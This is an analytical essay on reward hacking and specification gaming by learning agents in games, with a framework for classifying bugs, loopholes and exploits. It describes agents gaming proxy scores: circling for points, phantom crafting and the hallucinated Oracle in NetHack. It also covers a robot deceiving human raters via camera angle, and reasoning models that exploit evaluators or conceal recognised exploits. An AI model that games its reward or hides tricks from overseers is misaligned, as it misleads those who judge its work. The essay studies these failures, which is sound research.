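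Leaving the area is much easier to learn than coordinating an army, so a partly random agent is likely to discover it first. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. The published benchmark limits its help in another way too. Units in StarCraft II normally fight back when somebody attacks them, even without orders, but Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the learning side. (Other agents in the benchmark exploited the reward for damage by letting enemy shields recover.)

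The built-in AI and the training software may both have worked as their programmers intended. The designers had failed to specify what should happen when control of a unit passed between the two, or had specified it without considering that an agent might learn to put units under the built-in AI's control.

In the Doom case, the fault was in an imitation of the game. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scene from the shooter Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the agent from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The researchers recorded random play and trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. They then trained the agent entirely in this imitation of the game.

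In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. An earlier version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), describes the agent as moving "as if it has superpowers".

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned an approximation of Doom but couldn't track the number of monsters. The network's predictions depended partly on the agent's actions, so some sequences of movements led it to predict a room without fireballs. These movements don't prevent fireballs in Doom itself. The agent also received the network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the whole memory of the game engine.

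*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained agents inside a learned model of Doom, then tested them in the real game to measure how much they relied on the model's faults. In one version, where the model's predictions varied very little, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model, almost the maximum, but only 193 in the real game. An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game.

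The remedy was to raise the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the predictions are, from 0.10 to 1.15. The agent's average score in the learned model fell to 918, but its average in the real game rose to 1,092. Randomness probably helped because a trick that depends on an exact series of predictions stops working when the predictions vary. Raising the temperature further, to 1.30, lowered the real score to 753.

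### What to call box surfing

Sources describe box surfing in different ways. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues list it both as an emergent strategy and as a behaviour they would have liked to avoid. Quanta Magazine presents it as an innovative use of tools. These descriptions are compatible, because surfing can be a fault in the physics, a selected behaviour and tool use at the same time.

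"Simulator bug" is the least accurate of the labels for box surfing. OpenAI defined the movement action to apply force without requiring the agent to touch the ground, and the simulator applied that force as specified, so surfing is closer to a missing constraint than to an implementation bug. The ramp that went through the wall is a better example of a simulator failure. Surfing still relies on a fault in the arena's physics in a broader sense, because OpenAI wanted the arena to resemble the physical world, where nobody could ride a box that way.

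There is strong evidence that training selected for surfing. Surfing was possible from the first game, but it became established only after hundreds of millions of games, once forts and locked ramps had made it worth doing. The seekers then moved boxes slightly more during the main part of the game, and the hiders later responded by locking more boxes before it began.

Whether surfing counts as tool use depends on how the term is defined. If it only means using an object to do something otherwise impossible, the seekers clearly used the box as a tool, because it carried them to the fort and let them get over the wall. The unrealistic physics doesn't matter, since the agents had no other physics to work with.

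People often also expect a tool user to have some general skill with objects. Baker and colleagues tested this by retraining their agents on five new tasks in the same kind of environment. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did better on three of the tasks than agents that had started from scratch or only explored. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training and did no better in the end, even though they had spent most of their training building forts.

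On the two tasks that involved moving boxes into position, agents from the first phase, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as agents that had learned to surf. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be easily reused. The seekers had learned to ride boxes in a single arena with an unusual law of motion, and a robot that climbed onto a box in a real room would presumably not move.

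## Agents that earn the score without doing the task

The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena rode boxes in a way that no person could, but they did find the hiders, so their reward matched what they had achieved. In other cases, an agent earns a high reward without doing what the researchers wanted, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. This can happen even when the game runs exactly as its makers intended, because the fault may lie only in how the researchers measure success.

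Dharna and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" more broadly, to include engine exploits. They attribute a case to the reward if researchers usually fix it by changing what they reward, and to the environment if the usual fix is to remove bugs or add constraints. They admit that this distinction is fuzzy, partly because researchers can often choose between the two kinds of fix. For example, the StarCraft II team changed the boundary of the area where its agents had been handing control to the built-in AI. If the team had instead penalised the agents for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have attributed the case to the reward, even though the agents had behaved the same way.

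Asking whether the agent did what the score was supposed to measure is more informative. A case can also involve both kinds of fault. For example, the Q*bert agent that earned nearly a million points used what seems to be a software bug, and it never reached the second level.

### Why researchers reward a substitute

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent will practically never achieve one, so rewarding only wins would leave training with nothing to reinforce. Researchers therefore usually reward the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

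The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition for game-playing programs, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. They had learned to raise the score without progressing towards the amulet, which players must retrieve to win. Researchers also need proxies for goals that are hard to define, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation. Dharna and colleagues connect these cases to Goodhart's law, usually summarised as the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

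A proxy can work well in one part of a game and fail in the next. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, in which tens of thousands of actions can pass before anything important happens. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for reaching screens that looked different from those it had already seen. The agent soon left the starting room, but then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking around. The movement kept producing new screens, so the agent could earn rewards there without travelling. Whidden raised how different a screen had to be to earn a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

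### When going in circles pays

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward for a learning agent, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

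The game's makers could safely give points for targets, because people playing a racing game generally want to win the race. The score became a bad measure only when OpenAI made it the agent's sole aim.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when circling is worth it. Suppose that finishing the course takes 90 seconds and earns 1,000 points in total, after which the game ends. A circle in the lagoon takes 5 seconds and earns 60 points. After 17 circles, or 85 seconds, the circling boat has 1,020 points and can carry on. In general, circling beats finishing if:

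(time available ÷ time per circle) × points per circle > points for finishing

One remedy is a bonus for finishing. With a bonus of 2,000 points, finishing is worth 3,000, and the boat needs more than 50 circles, or 250 seconds, to beat that. If the game also stops after three minutes, the boat has time for only 36 circles, worth 2,160 points, so finishing scores more. But the boat can do better still by circling for the first 90 seconds, which earns 1,080 points, and then completing the course just before time runs out, for a total of 4,080. With the bonus and the time limit, the boat would finish, but it would still spend half the time circling. Preventing the targets from reappearing would remove the problem.

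Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon. So researchers can't judge a reward without also examining the environment.

The StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recover had a similar opportunity. Their designers rewarded them for damage to a unit's hit points or shields, and units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents would spare a unit they could have killed, wait for its shields to recover, and then damage them again. Suppose a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. If the agents kill it immediately, they get credit for 150 points of damage. If they first deplete its shields and let them recover fully four times, they get credit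 for 350. The shields worked as the game's makers intended, and the agents did inflict all the damage they were credited with.

Not every agent that goes after easy points is hacking its reward. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested a standard learning algorithm on games they had designed to mislead it. In one of them, Flower, a seed is worth nothing, but it grows into a flower worth ten points if the player leaves it alone. The agent learned a route past all the plants, then became so quick that they no longer had time to grow, and its score fell. It had not gamed the score, since it averaged only about 229 points, while a planning program that could simulate the consequences of its moves averaged about 605.

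### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

An agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft showed both failures. It got credit for items it couldn't use, and it earned less in total than it would have by making them properly.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions a second. Trial and error alone was almost hopeless, because the agent has to attack a tree 60 times in a row to collect a single log, which random key presses will practically never do. The researchers therefore first trained a model to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online videos of the game. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so a second model, trained on recordings of paid players, inferred them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the imitator, which they call the foundation model,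 to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes.

Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, so it had the same problem as NetHack's amulet. The researchers rewarded 15 kinds of item, most of them steps on the way to the pickaxe. A crafting table or a wooden pickaxe earned one point, an iron pickaxe four and a diamond pickaxe eight. They also limited how many of most items would count, so the agent could earn points for 20 planks, at a twentieth of a point each, but for only one crafting table. These limits prevented a loop like the one in CoastRunners for every item except diamonds and diamond pickaxes, which had no limit.

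The agent got around the reward through Minecraft's recipe book, a menu of items the player can make. Normally, the player clicks an item, the game moves the ingredients into a crafting grid, and the player takes out the finished item, which uses up the ingredients. Dharna and colleagues explain that if the player clicks an item and closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the grid, the item can appear in the inventory anyway. The player spends no ingredients but can't use the item, and the game doesn't record any crafting.

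This glitch is harmless to a human player, since an unusable crafting table gives no advantage. It mattered to the agent only because the researchers rewarded it for obtaining an item, and their software counted the phantom as obtained. Rewarding possession was reasonable because the list included logs and iron ore, which players gather, as well as tools, which they craft. But if the researchers had also required a record of crafting for the crafted items, the agent would have received no reward for the phantoms.

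The crafting table was an especially bad item to fake. A player has to place one on the ground to make a wooden pickaxe, needs that pickaxe to mine stone, and needs stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace. An agent with a phantom table got the point but could not make the wooden pickaxe. The limit of one table may have made this worse, because if the phantom used up the reward, a real table would add to the score only through the tools it made possible.

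Training could still favour this dead end, because it gave less weight to later rewards. Baker and colleagues multiplied the value of a reward by 0.999 for every action that came before it. Skilled players typically take about 970 actions to make a crafting table and 1,390 to make wooden tools. Over the 420 actions in between, a reward of 1 point shrinks to about 0.66 points (0.999⁴²⁰), so that is what a wooden pickaxe is worth to an agent that has just made a table and is certain to make the pickaxe next. A beginner that makes the pickaxe only one time in 20 can expect just 0.03 points from it, so it loses almost nothing by faking the table.

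The agent did not learn to craft phantoms when the researchers started from what they called the early-game model. Dharna and colleagues describe this model as trained only on the first few minutes of human play, but Baker and colleagues, who made it, report that they trained the foundation model further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first five minutes of new games. People spend much of that time making tables and simple tools. After this training, the model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before and crafted 5.5 times as many items overall.

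The researchers attribute this to the early-game model being more likely to craft items properly from the start. Real tables then led to pickaxes, and pickaxes led to further rewards. Reinforcement learning also penalised the agent for departing from the model it had started with, especially early in training, so the agent would have tended to keep these habits. If it now made the pickaxe nine times out of ten, it would lose 0.59 points on the pickaxe alone by making a phantom table, and more on the stone and iron tools that came later. So even if the agent came across the glitch again, it would have an incentive to abandon it. This is a plausible hypothesis, but Dharna and colleagues don't report testing it directly by correcting the reward and repeating the training from the foundation model.

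The starting model strongly affected the results. The agent that started from the early-game model reached a reward of 25, made iron pickaxes in more than 80 per cent of games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. The agent that started from the foundation model reached a reward of only about 13.

It isn't clear how much of this gap the glitch caused. Dharna and colleagues write that the agent trained from the foundation model didn't even learn what it needed to make a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues reported in 2022 that it had learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, and then failed to smelt the ore. Players can't make iron ore from a recipe, and mining it requires at least a stone pickaxe, so this agent must have had real tools some of the time. Baker and colleagues attributed the failure to the foundation model's very low chance of smelting iron before reinforcement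 learning began.

Phantom furnaces might reconcile the two accounts, because an agent can't smelt anything in a furnace it can't place, but neither group of researchers reports that this happened. Jeff Clune worked on both papers, so the story of the glitch is more than hearsay, but it was published four years after the experiment.

### The hallucinated Oracle

The Oracle is a character who lives several levels down in NetHack's dungeon. One standard task for learning agents gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing before that. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) write in *Motif* that nobody had made meaningful progress on this task without showing the agent how humans play.

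The Motif method adds a second reward based on a language model's general knowledge. NetHack often displays a short message, such as "The door opens." The researchers had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compare pairs of these messages and choose the one that suggested better progress. They used 500,000 pairs to train a small neural network to assign a reward to any message. The agent learned from both this reward and the task's own reward.

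To discourage agents from collecting the same message repeatedly, Klissarov and colleagues also divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game. The second appearance is therefore worth an eighth of the first and the third a twenty-seventh, and even endless repetition brings the total to only about 1.2 times the first reward. Under this rule, the CoastRunners agent would have gained little by staying in its lagoon.

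The precaution did not protect the task's own reward. The agent almost never went past the first level, where there is no Oracle, yet it appeared to find the Oracle in about 30 per cent of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40 per cent according to Dharna and colleagues. Either figure would have been a breakthrough if it were real. The researchers discovered the problem when they examined how the agent played.

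Instead, the agent survived on the first level for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, which keep changing at random. The agent then looked for another monster and stayed near it, and didn't fight back if it attacked. If the agent survived and the monster happened to look like the Oracle before the hallucination wore off, the software recorded the task as complete.

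NetHack worked properly, since hallucination is supposed to disguise monsters. The fault was in the success test, which checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle. Both this test and the Minecraft reward relied on a sign that is nearly always accurate in ordinary play. The success rate came from the same faulty test, so it could not have revealed the problem, and somebody had to look at what the agent was doing.

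Earlier agents could have used the same trick but didn't find it. It takes a long series of steps, and the task gives no reward until the last one. An agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the task's reward alone never discovered it. Agents trained with Motif's extra reward generally lived longer and killed more monsters, so they were more likely to meet a yellow mold and survive. The game's prompts about eating a corpse on the floor were also among the messages with the highest rewards. So the agent probably had a reason to go near corpses long before it first hallucinated, although the researchers don't make this connection.

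The researchers suspected that better exploration had exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game, but this one case doesn't establish that stronger agents generally find more exploits. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. They mainly asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions".

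Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition" because the unwanted behaviour appeared only when they combined two rewards that had seemed harmless separately. The term describes how the agent came to find the trick, but the task's reward was already faulty, since any agent that met a hallucinated Oracle would have received the 50 points, with or without Motif.

The researchers also tried a version of the task in which success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. Agents trained with Motif still performed well, though they succeeded less often than in the original version.

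## How to decide which it is

A single label fits many of these cases badly. The agent that hallucinated the Oracle in NetHack obeyed the rules of the game, took advantage of a faulty success test, and earned a reward for something it hadn't done. "Exploit" and "reward hacking" are both right, and "bug" is right about the test but wrong about the game. It is more useful to ask five separate questions:

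1. Did the agent select the behaviour, meaning that it occurs because training, search or the agent's own choice favoured its effects?
2. Does the code do what its authors meant it to do?
3. Do the rules allow the behaviour?
4. Does the score credit the behaviour even though the agent has not done the task?
5. Do the designers accept the behaviour once they see it?

This list rearranges the definitions of a bug, a loophole, an exploit and reward hacking so that an investigator can check one thing at a time. It is not an established scheme. If the code doesn't do what its programmers meant, there is a bug, whatever the other answers are. An agent that has selected a behaviour because of the bug is exploiting it. If the rules allow something that the designers reject, it is usually a loophole, unless they planned it and later changed their minds. An agent that has learned to collect the score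 without doing the task is hacking its reward.

Emergence has no question of its own because it can accompany any set of answers.

### Did the agent select the behaviour?

The simplest test is to compare how often the behaviour occurs before and after training. Suppose an untrained agent does something strange in 2 per cent of its games. If a trained agent also does it in 2 per cent, training has probably not favoured it, and the agent triggers it by accident. If the trained agent does it in 90 per cent, training has very likely favoured it.

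Bergdahl and colleagues published what is in effect a comparison of their agents' movements at two points in training, on a map with a wall that the agents could walk through. After 5 million steps, the agents were spread evenly over the map. By the end of training, they were taking a nearly optimal route to their goals, straight through the wall.

The test needs enough games. A behaviour with a true rate of 2 per cent will occur at least four times in about one batch of 100 games in seven, so a rise from two games to four could easily be chance. A rise from two to ninety is too large to be chance, but the trained agent may just be reaching the part of the game where the behaviour occurs more often. Suppose a glitch occurs on half of all visits to a game's fifth level, whatever the agent does. An untrained agent that gets there in 4 games out of 100 will meet the glitch in about 2 of them,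 and a trained agent that gets there in 96 will meet it in about 48. Counting glitches per visit instead of per game gives the same rate, one half, for both agents.

A more convincing check is to retrain the agent with the behaviour still possible but no longer useful. If the behaviour fades, training had favoured it for its effects. The controls in Packard's model, where mutation rates drifted at random, served a similar purpose.

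Investigators can also replace the agent with a random or older one. If the behaviour continues at the same rate, it depends little on the original agent's skill. If it disappears, the original agent helped produce it, but the game may still contain the fault. Phantom crafting disappeared when OpenAI started training from a different model, although nobody had repaired Minecraft's recipe book. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the NetHack case that researchers should never assume an environment is free of reward hacks, since a more capable search may find one that earlier methods missed.

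The NPCs in Elite Dangerous did not train, so it is useful to compare them before and after they won fights with a hybrid weapon. If winning made hybrids more likely, a growing share of modified weapons should have become hybrids during the week. Allen's account in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug* instead links the hybrids to the number of modified weapons, so the share should have stayed constant.

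If 2 per cent of modified weapons became hybrids (an invented rate), a session with 50 modified weapons would contain one hybrid on average, and a session with 100 would contain two. A player who counted only hybrids would see the number double and might think the NPCs were learning. Dividing by the number of modified weapons gives 2 per cent both times. Allen gives no counts, so this reasoning is based on his explanation of the code, not on measurements.

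### Does the code work, and do the rules allow it?

The best evidence about the code comes from tracing each step from the agent's action to the strange result and comparing it with what the code's author intended. Allen did this for the hybrid weapons and Adams for the cats. It usually requires the source code and someone who remembers what it was for. Without a trace, calling the behaviour a bug is only a good guess, as with Q*bert's blinking platforms.

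A second test is to repair the suspected fault, change nothing else, and run the game again. Frontier did not get a clear result from this test because it had already made hybrids rare by removing most of the NPCs' modified weapons. It would have needed to restore those weapons with the repair in place. Allen said he had fixed the problem he found but couldn't "promise it's the last one".

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* that learning agents make the result harder to interpret. They trained agents to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of the ice hockey game EA Sports NHL 26. Two runs on the same version of the game, with different random starting values, each found a scoring strategy that the other missed. If a strategy is absent after a repair, the repair may have worked, or the new agent may have learned something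 else.

If the old agent fails against the repaired goalie, that doesn't show that the repair worked either. The agent's policy fits the old goalie so closely that a slight change can make it fail, even if a person could still score in the same way. Fuchs and colleagues therefore have playtesters imitate the old strategy by hand. If the behaviour survives the repair, however, the repair was incomplete or aimed at the wrong fault.

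If a game has written rules, reading them can show whether they allow a behaviour. Traveller has a rulebook and Minecraft has recipes, but OpenAI's arena had no rule about riding on boxes. When no rule covers a behaviour, the accurate answer is that the rules neither allow nor forbid it.

### Is the score right, and do the designers mind?

To find out whether a score reflects the task, researchers need a second measure that doesn't have the same weakness. Ha and Schmidhuber had such a measure because they could test their Doom agent in the real game. In NetHack, checking which dungeon level the agent had reached would have been enough to raise suspicion, since the Oracle is never on the first level.

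Watching the agent often works, but the observer needs more information than the scoring system uses. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that OpenAI trained to grasp objects, with people judging from video clips whether it had succeeded. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. Anyone else watching from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake.

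Designers show whether they accept a behaviour by what they say and by what they patch, ban or keep. Any answer should state when they held that view, because designers change their minds, and which designers held it, because there can be more than one group. In CoastRunners, the studio that made the game presumably had no objection to a player who circled in a lagoon for points, but OpenAI, which had set the agent its task, did. For research agents, the last column of the table below therefore refers to the researchers' view.

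### The main cases compared

| Case | Did the agent select it? | Does the code do what its authors meant? | Do the rules allow it? | Does the score credit it without the task? | Do the designers accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid weapons in Elite Dangerous | No | No | No | No score | No |
| NPCs' engineered weapons in Elite Dangerous | No | Yes | Yes | No score | Only at first |
| Drunk cats in Dwarf Fortress | No | No | Yes, except the dose | No score | No |
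| AlphaGo's fifth-line move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EURISKO's many cheap ships | Yes, with Lenat's help | No code in the tournament | Yes | No | Mostly |
| EURISKO's lifeboat | Yes, with Lenat's help | No code in the tournament | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Box surfing | Yes | Yes, in a narrow sense | Silent | No | Reluctantly |
| Ramp pushed through the wall | Yes | No | Silent | No | No |
| StarCraft II units handed to the built-in AI | Yes | Probably | Silent | Yes | No |
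| StarCraft II shields left to recover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vanishing fireballs in the imitation of Doom | Yes | Nobody wrote the rules | Not in Doom itself | Yes | No |
| Q*bert's blinking platforms | Yes | Probably not | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Circling in CoastRunners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phantom crafting in Minecraft | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hallucinated Oracle in NetHack | Yes | Yes in the game, no in the success test | Yes | Yes | No |

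Whether an agent selected a behaviour and whether that behaviour depends on a bug are separate questions, so a strange event can be both a bug and the agent's own doing, or neither. An agent can select a behaviour that depends on a bug (the ramp) or one that doesn't (AlphaGo's move). It can also have no part in an event, whether a bug caused it (the hybrids) or the code worked as designed (the engineered weapons).

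Some answers in the table are uncertain only because information is missing. For example, someone with Q*bert's code and enough patience could probably find out why the platforms blink. Other cases would be hard to decide even for an investigator who had read all the code.

Box surfing is hard to classify because the code applied force as OpenAI had specified but did not produce the realistic arena OpenAI wanted. The table counts only departures from the specification as bugs, because counting every departure from what the developers wanted would make nearly every disappointment with a program a bug.

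How to classify the StarCraft II handover depends on how one describes the task. If the task was to win battles, the agents did it by the quickest route available. But Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the team wanted to train learning agents to control the units, and by that description the agents raised their score without doing the task. EURISKO's lifeboat is hard to classify for the same reason, since restarting a lost battle wins the contest but involves little actual warfare. Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by writing down before training what would count as doing the task.

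The imitation of Doom is odd in a different way, because nobody wrote the rule that let the agent extinguish a fireball. Ha and Schmidhuber wrote the code that trained the network, and that code presumably worked. But it is sensible to judge the imitation against Doom itself, and by that standard it was wrong.

### What if the category depends on the repair?

Dharna and colleagues sort their game cases into faulty rewards and faulty environments largely by whether the fix changed the reward or the environment, so the StarCraft II handover could have gone in either group. The hiders that ran away forever with a wall are even harder to classify, because OpenAI changed both the reward and the arena.

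The grasping robot doesn't fit the principle. Dharna and colleagues list it under faulty rewards, but OpenAI solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the people giving the rewards judge depth, without changing the basis on which they gave them.

Training tends to favour an unwanted behaviour that earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Researchers can remove that advantage by reducing the reward for the behaviour or by making the behaviour impossible. In CoastRunners, they could stop giving points for targets or stop the targets from reappearing. Either change would end the circling, because it depended on both the points and the reappearing targets. The success of one change therefore doesn't prove that the reward, or the environment, was the part at fault.

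I think this argument shows that there is no sharp line between faulty rewards and faulty environments. Two teams could train the same agent in the same lagoon and classify the case differently because they chose different repairs. That would make no sense if the categories described what the agent had done.

The argument weakens the five questions much less, because their answers describe the behaviour before anyone repairs it. Whatever OpenAI had changed in CoastRunners, it would still be true that training had selected the circling, that the game had worked, and that the score had gone up without the boat finishing the race. The table's remaining uncertainty comes from unclear intentions and tasks, which choosing a repair doesn't clarify.

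The choice of repair still matters. A penalty may only delay a behaviour, as it did with the hiders that trapped seekers in corners. A wall or a corrected line of code can make the behaviour impossible for every later agent, whatever its reward. But designers may want to keep the feature that allows the behaviour if it also makes good play possible, as the movable boxes did.

### Automated testers and the missing verdict

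Game studios have to make these decisions on a large scale. According to *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023), the shooter Battlefield V had 601 features to test, which would take people about half a million hours, or some 300 working years. Agents can do much of the playing, but something still has to decide which of the odd things they run into are faults. Software testers call whatever makes this decision an oracle. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that a testing system has to support separate claims about how much of the game it covers and how accurate its verdicts are.

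The early experiments mostly avoided the second problem. Besides the wall, Bergdahl and colleagues planted five areas where a character would get stuck in a small map. When they marked where their agents ran out of time, all five areas were obvious. The researchers had made the faults themselves, so nobody needed to decide whether they were faults.

Fuchs and colleagues worked on a real game, where nobody knew the right answers in advance. They gave a learning agent the same controls as a human player, limited how quickly it could act, and rewarded it mainly for scoring against the goalie. In 20 ordinary training runs, it always settled on one of two strategies, a snapshot from the left or a backhand from the right. To find others, they trained agents one after another and gave no reward for a goal that used the same type of shot within two metres of a strategy already found. One series of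 ten agents took 14 hours, and another of 30 took 48 hours.

Six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found and that were still in the old version of the game used for the experiment. The method could not distinguish those six from the others. A hockey game should have some good ways to score, and the agent received the same reward for using a well-designed one as for exploiting a hole in the goalie's defence, so someone from the development team had to review the list.

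Fuchs and colleagues also doubt that anyone could define the exploits in advance, because they look so different from one another. Their own software, for example, recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so it missed the ways the agent later found to score without shooting.

Language models can at least read a quest description and compare it with what happens in the game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a tester built around OpenAI's GPT-4o and tried on 20 tasks in two commercial online games. TITAN used several checks, called oracles, to detect bugs. A crash always counted as a bug. If 20 actions in a row produced no progress, the model had to consider whether it had made a mistake or the game was broken. Another check flagged actions that took far longer than usual, such as ten seconds instead of one.

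TITAN completed 95 per cent of the tasks and found 82 per cent of the bugs that developers had previously reported in them, along with four new ones. In one quest, the player had to defeat six enemies, but the game sometimes moved on after five. This was easy to classify as a bug because the quest's own text stated the requirement. Another new bug let characters pass through walls and floors because collision data had failed to load. Bergdahl and colleagues had deliberately built a wall with a similar flaw.

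About 30 per cent of TITAN's alarms were false, mostly because of how the software simplified the game state for the model. Wang and colleagues report that human testers found only about 18 per cent of the bugs, but these testers were new to both games, and the paper gives conflicting counts of what the other methods found in the second game. The comparison is therefore less reliable than TITAN's own results.

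Judging from pictures alone is harder. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, gave a model 19,738 frames from 41 hours of gameplay video and asked whether each contained a bug. With a single prompt, the model was right about 72 per cent of the frames, but half of the frames it flagged had no bug. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) tested whether models could describe glitches in raw video and identify when they occurred, which was also very difficult for current models.

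The most recent results are much better, though under favourable conditions. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, tested language models on an unpublished role-playing game, which could not have been in the models' training data. Their tester, Buddy, mostly receives the state of the game directly and gives commands such as "talk to this character". Its problem reports must include both the expected and the observed behaviour. Buddy has no access to the game's source code, so it in effect has to guess the specification.

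Maniar and Banatt prepared 48 quests, each in a clean version and a version with one planted bug. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 bugs. A judge confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports and left one undecided. Astra's reports also described 11 distinct bugs that nobody had planted. Argon was less precise, with 6 false alarms in 56 reports. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna found fewer planted bugs, 26 and 21 respectively, but they had 30 minutes per trial instead of 45.

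The judge was another copy of GPT-6.1 Sol, with access to the source code, a record of the play and the list of planted bugs. It therefore had far more information about the designers' intentions than the tester did. For the unplanted bugs, it had only the code and the record to rely on, which is closer to what a studio would have.

Buddy's successful runs can also be reused for repeat testing. A language model converts a run into a fixed script, which testers can replay on later versions of the game without a model. One script completes the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Testers could presumably replay an exploit the same way after a repair, rather than retrain an agent that might learn something else. But some of the scripts failed at first because they relied on the recorded position of a character who had since moved, so testers would still need to find out why a replay failed.

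Maniar and Banatt class 11 of the 48 planted bugs as design concerns, which include problems of balance. In their example of a balance problem, an item required for a quest appears 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 50, so a player would need 200 attempts on average instead of two. The code may be applying the number it was given correctly, and many games contain items that are meant to be that rare. The judge could look up the intended number, but in an unfinished game with no list of intended numbers, a designer would have to say whether 0.5 per cent was a mistake.

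## Language-model agents that can tell what the designer meant

Buddy can report bugs without seeing a game's source code because a language model can often infer what the designers wanted from a quest's text. That ability also matters when a language model plays to win. It makes little sense to ask whether the seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena knew that box surfing was unwelcome, because their reward was their only information about what OpenAI wanted. A language model's training text covers the rules of chess and many cheating scandals, and the model can usually explain why a player shouldn't rearrange the pieces. If it rearranges them anyway, we can ask whether it recognised this as an exploit.

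Dharna and colleagues conclude from several cases that large models trained on internet data still fail in the older ways, and that their abilities can make these failures worse. An agent that understands what a designer wants might be expected to exploit fewer faults, but it still needs a reason to comply, and a reward based only on the score doesn't provide one.

An agent knowingly exploits a bug or loophole if it recognises that the people who set the task would object, and uses it anyway. To recognise this, the agent must have information about what those people want and be able to act on it, for example by explaining the rule it is breaking or by hiding the trick from a supervisor, but it doesn't have to be conscious. An agent that could have worked out that a trick was unwelcome, but never did, is not exploiting it knowingly.

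The five questions in the previous section don't show whether an agent knows it is exploiting a mistake. Suppose two agents each open a file that contains the solution to a puzzle. One thinks the author left the file as a hint for players, while the other has worked out that somebody left it there by mistake. The answers to the five questions are the same for both agents, but only the second is knowingly exploiting the file.

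### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence is the agent's own reasoning, since many language models write out a chain of thought before they act. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a way to score this text on coding tasks. Two other language models judge, among other things, whether the agent considers the intended purpose of its solution, whether it predicts what the automatic evaluator will accept, and how fully it describes an exploit. A description gets the top score only if another agent could use it to reproduce the exploit. Separate scores are useful because an agent can predict what an evaluator will accept without taking advantage of it.

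However, an agent may recognise an exploit and not mention it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Training raised the rate of exploits by 32 to 170 per cent. The trained models also more often mentioned facts that made an exploit possible, for example that they could get a high score without knowing what the task was. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models thought about such facts more often or only mentioned them more. For most of the leading models in the study, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning or none at all.

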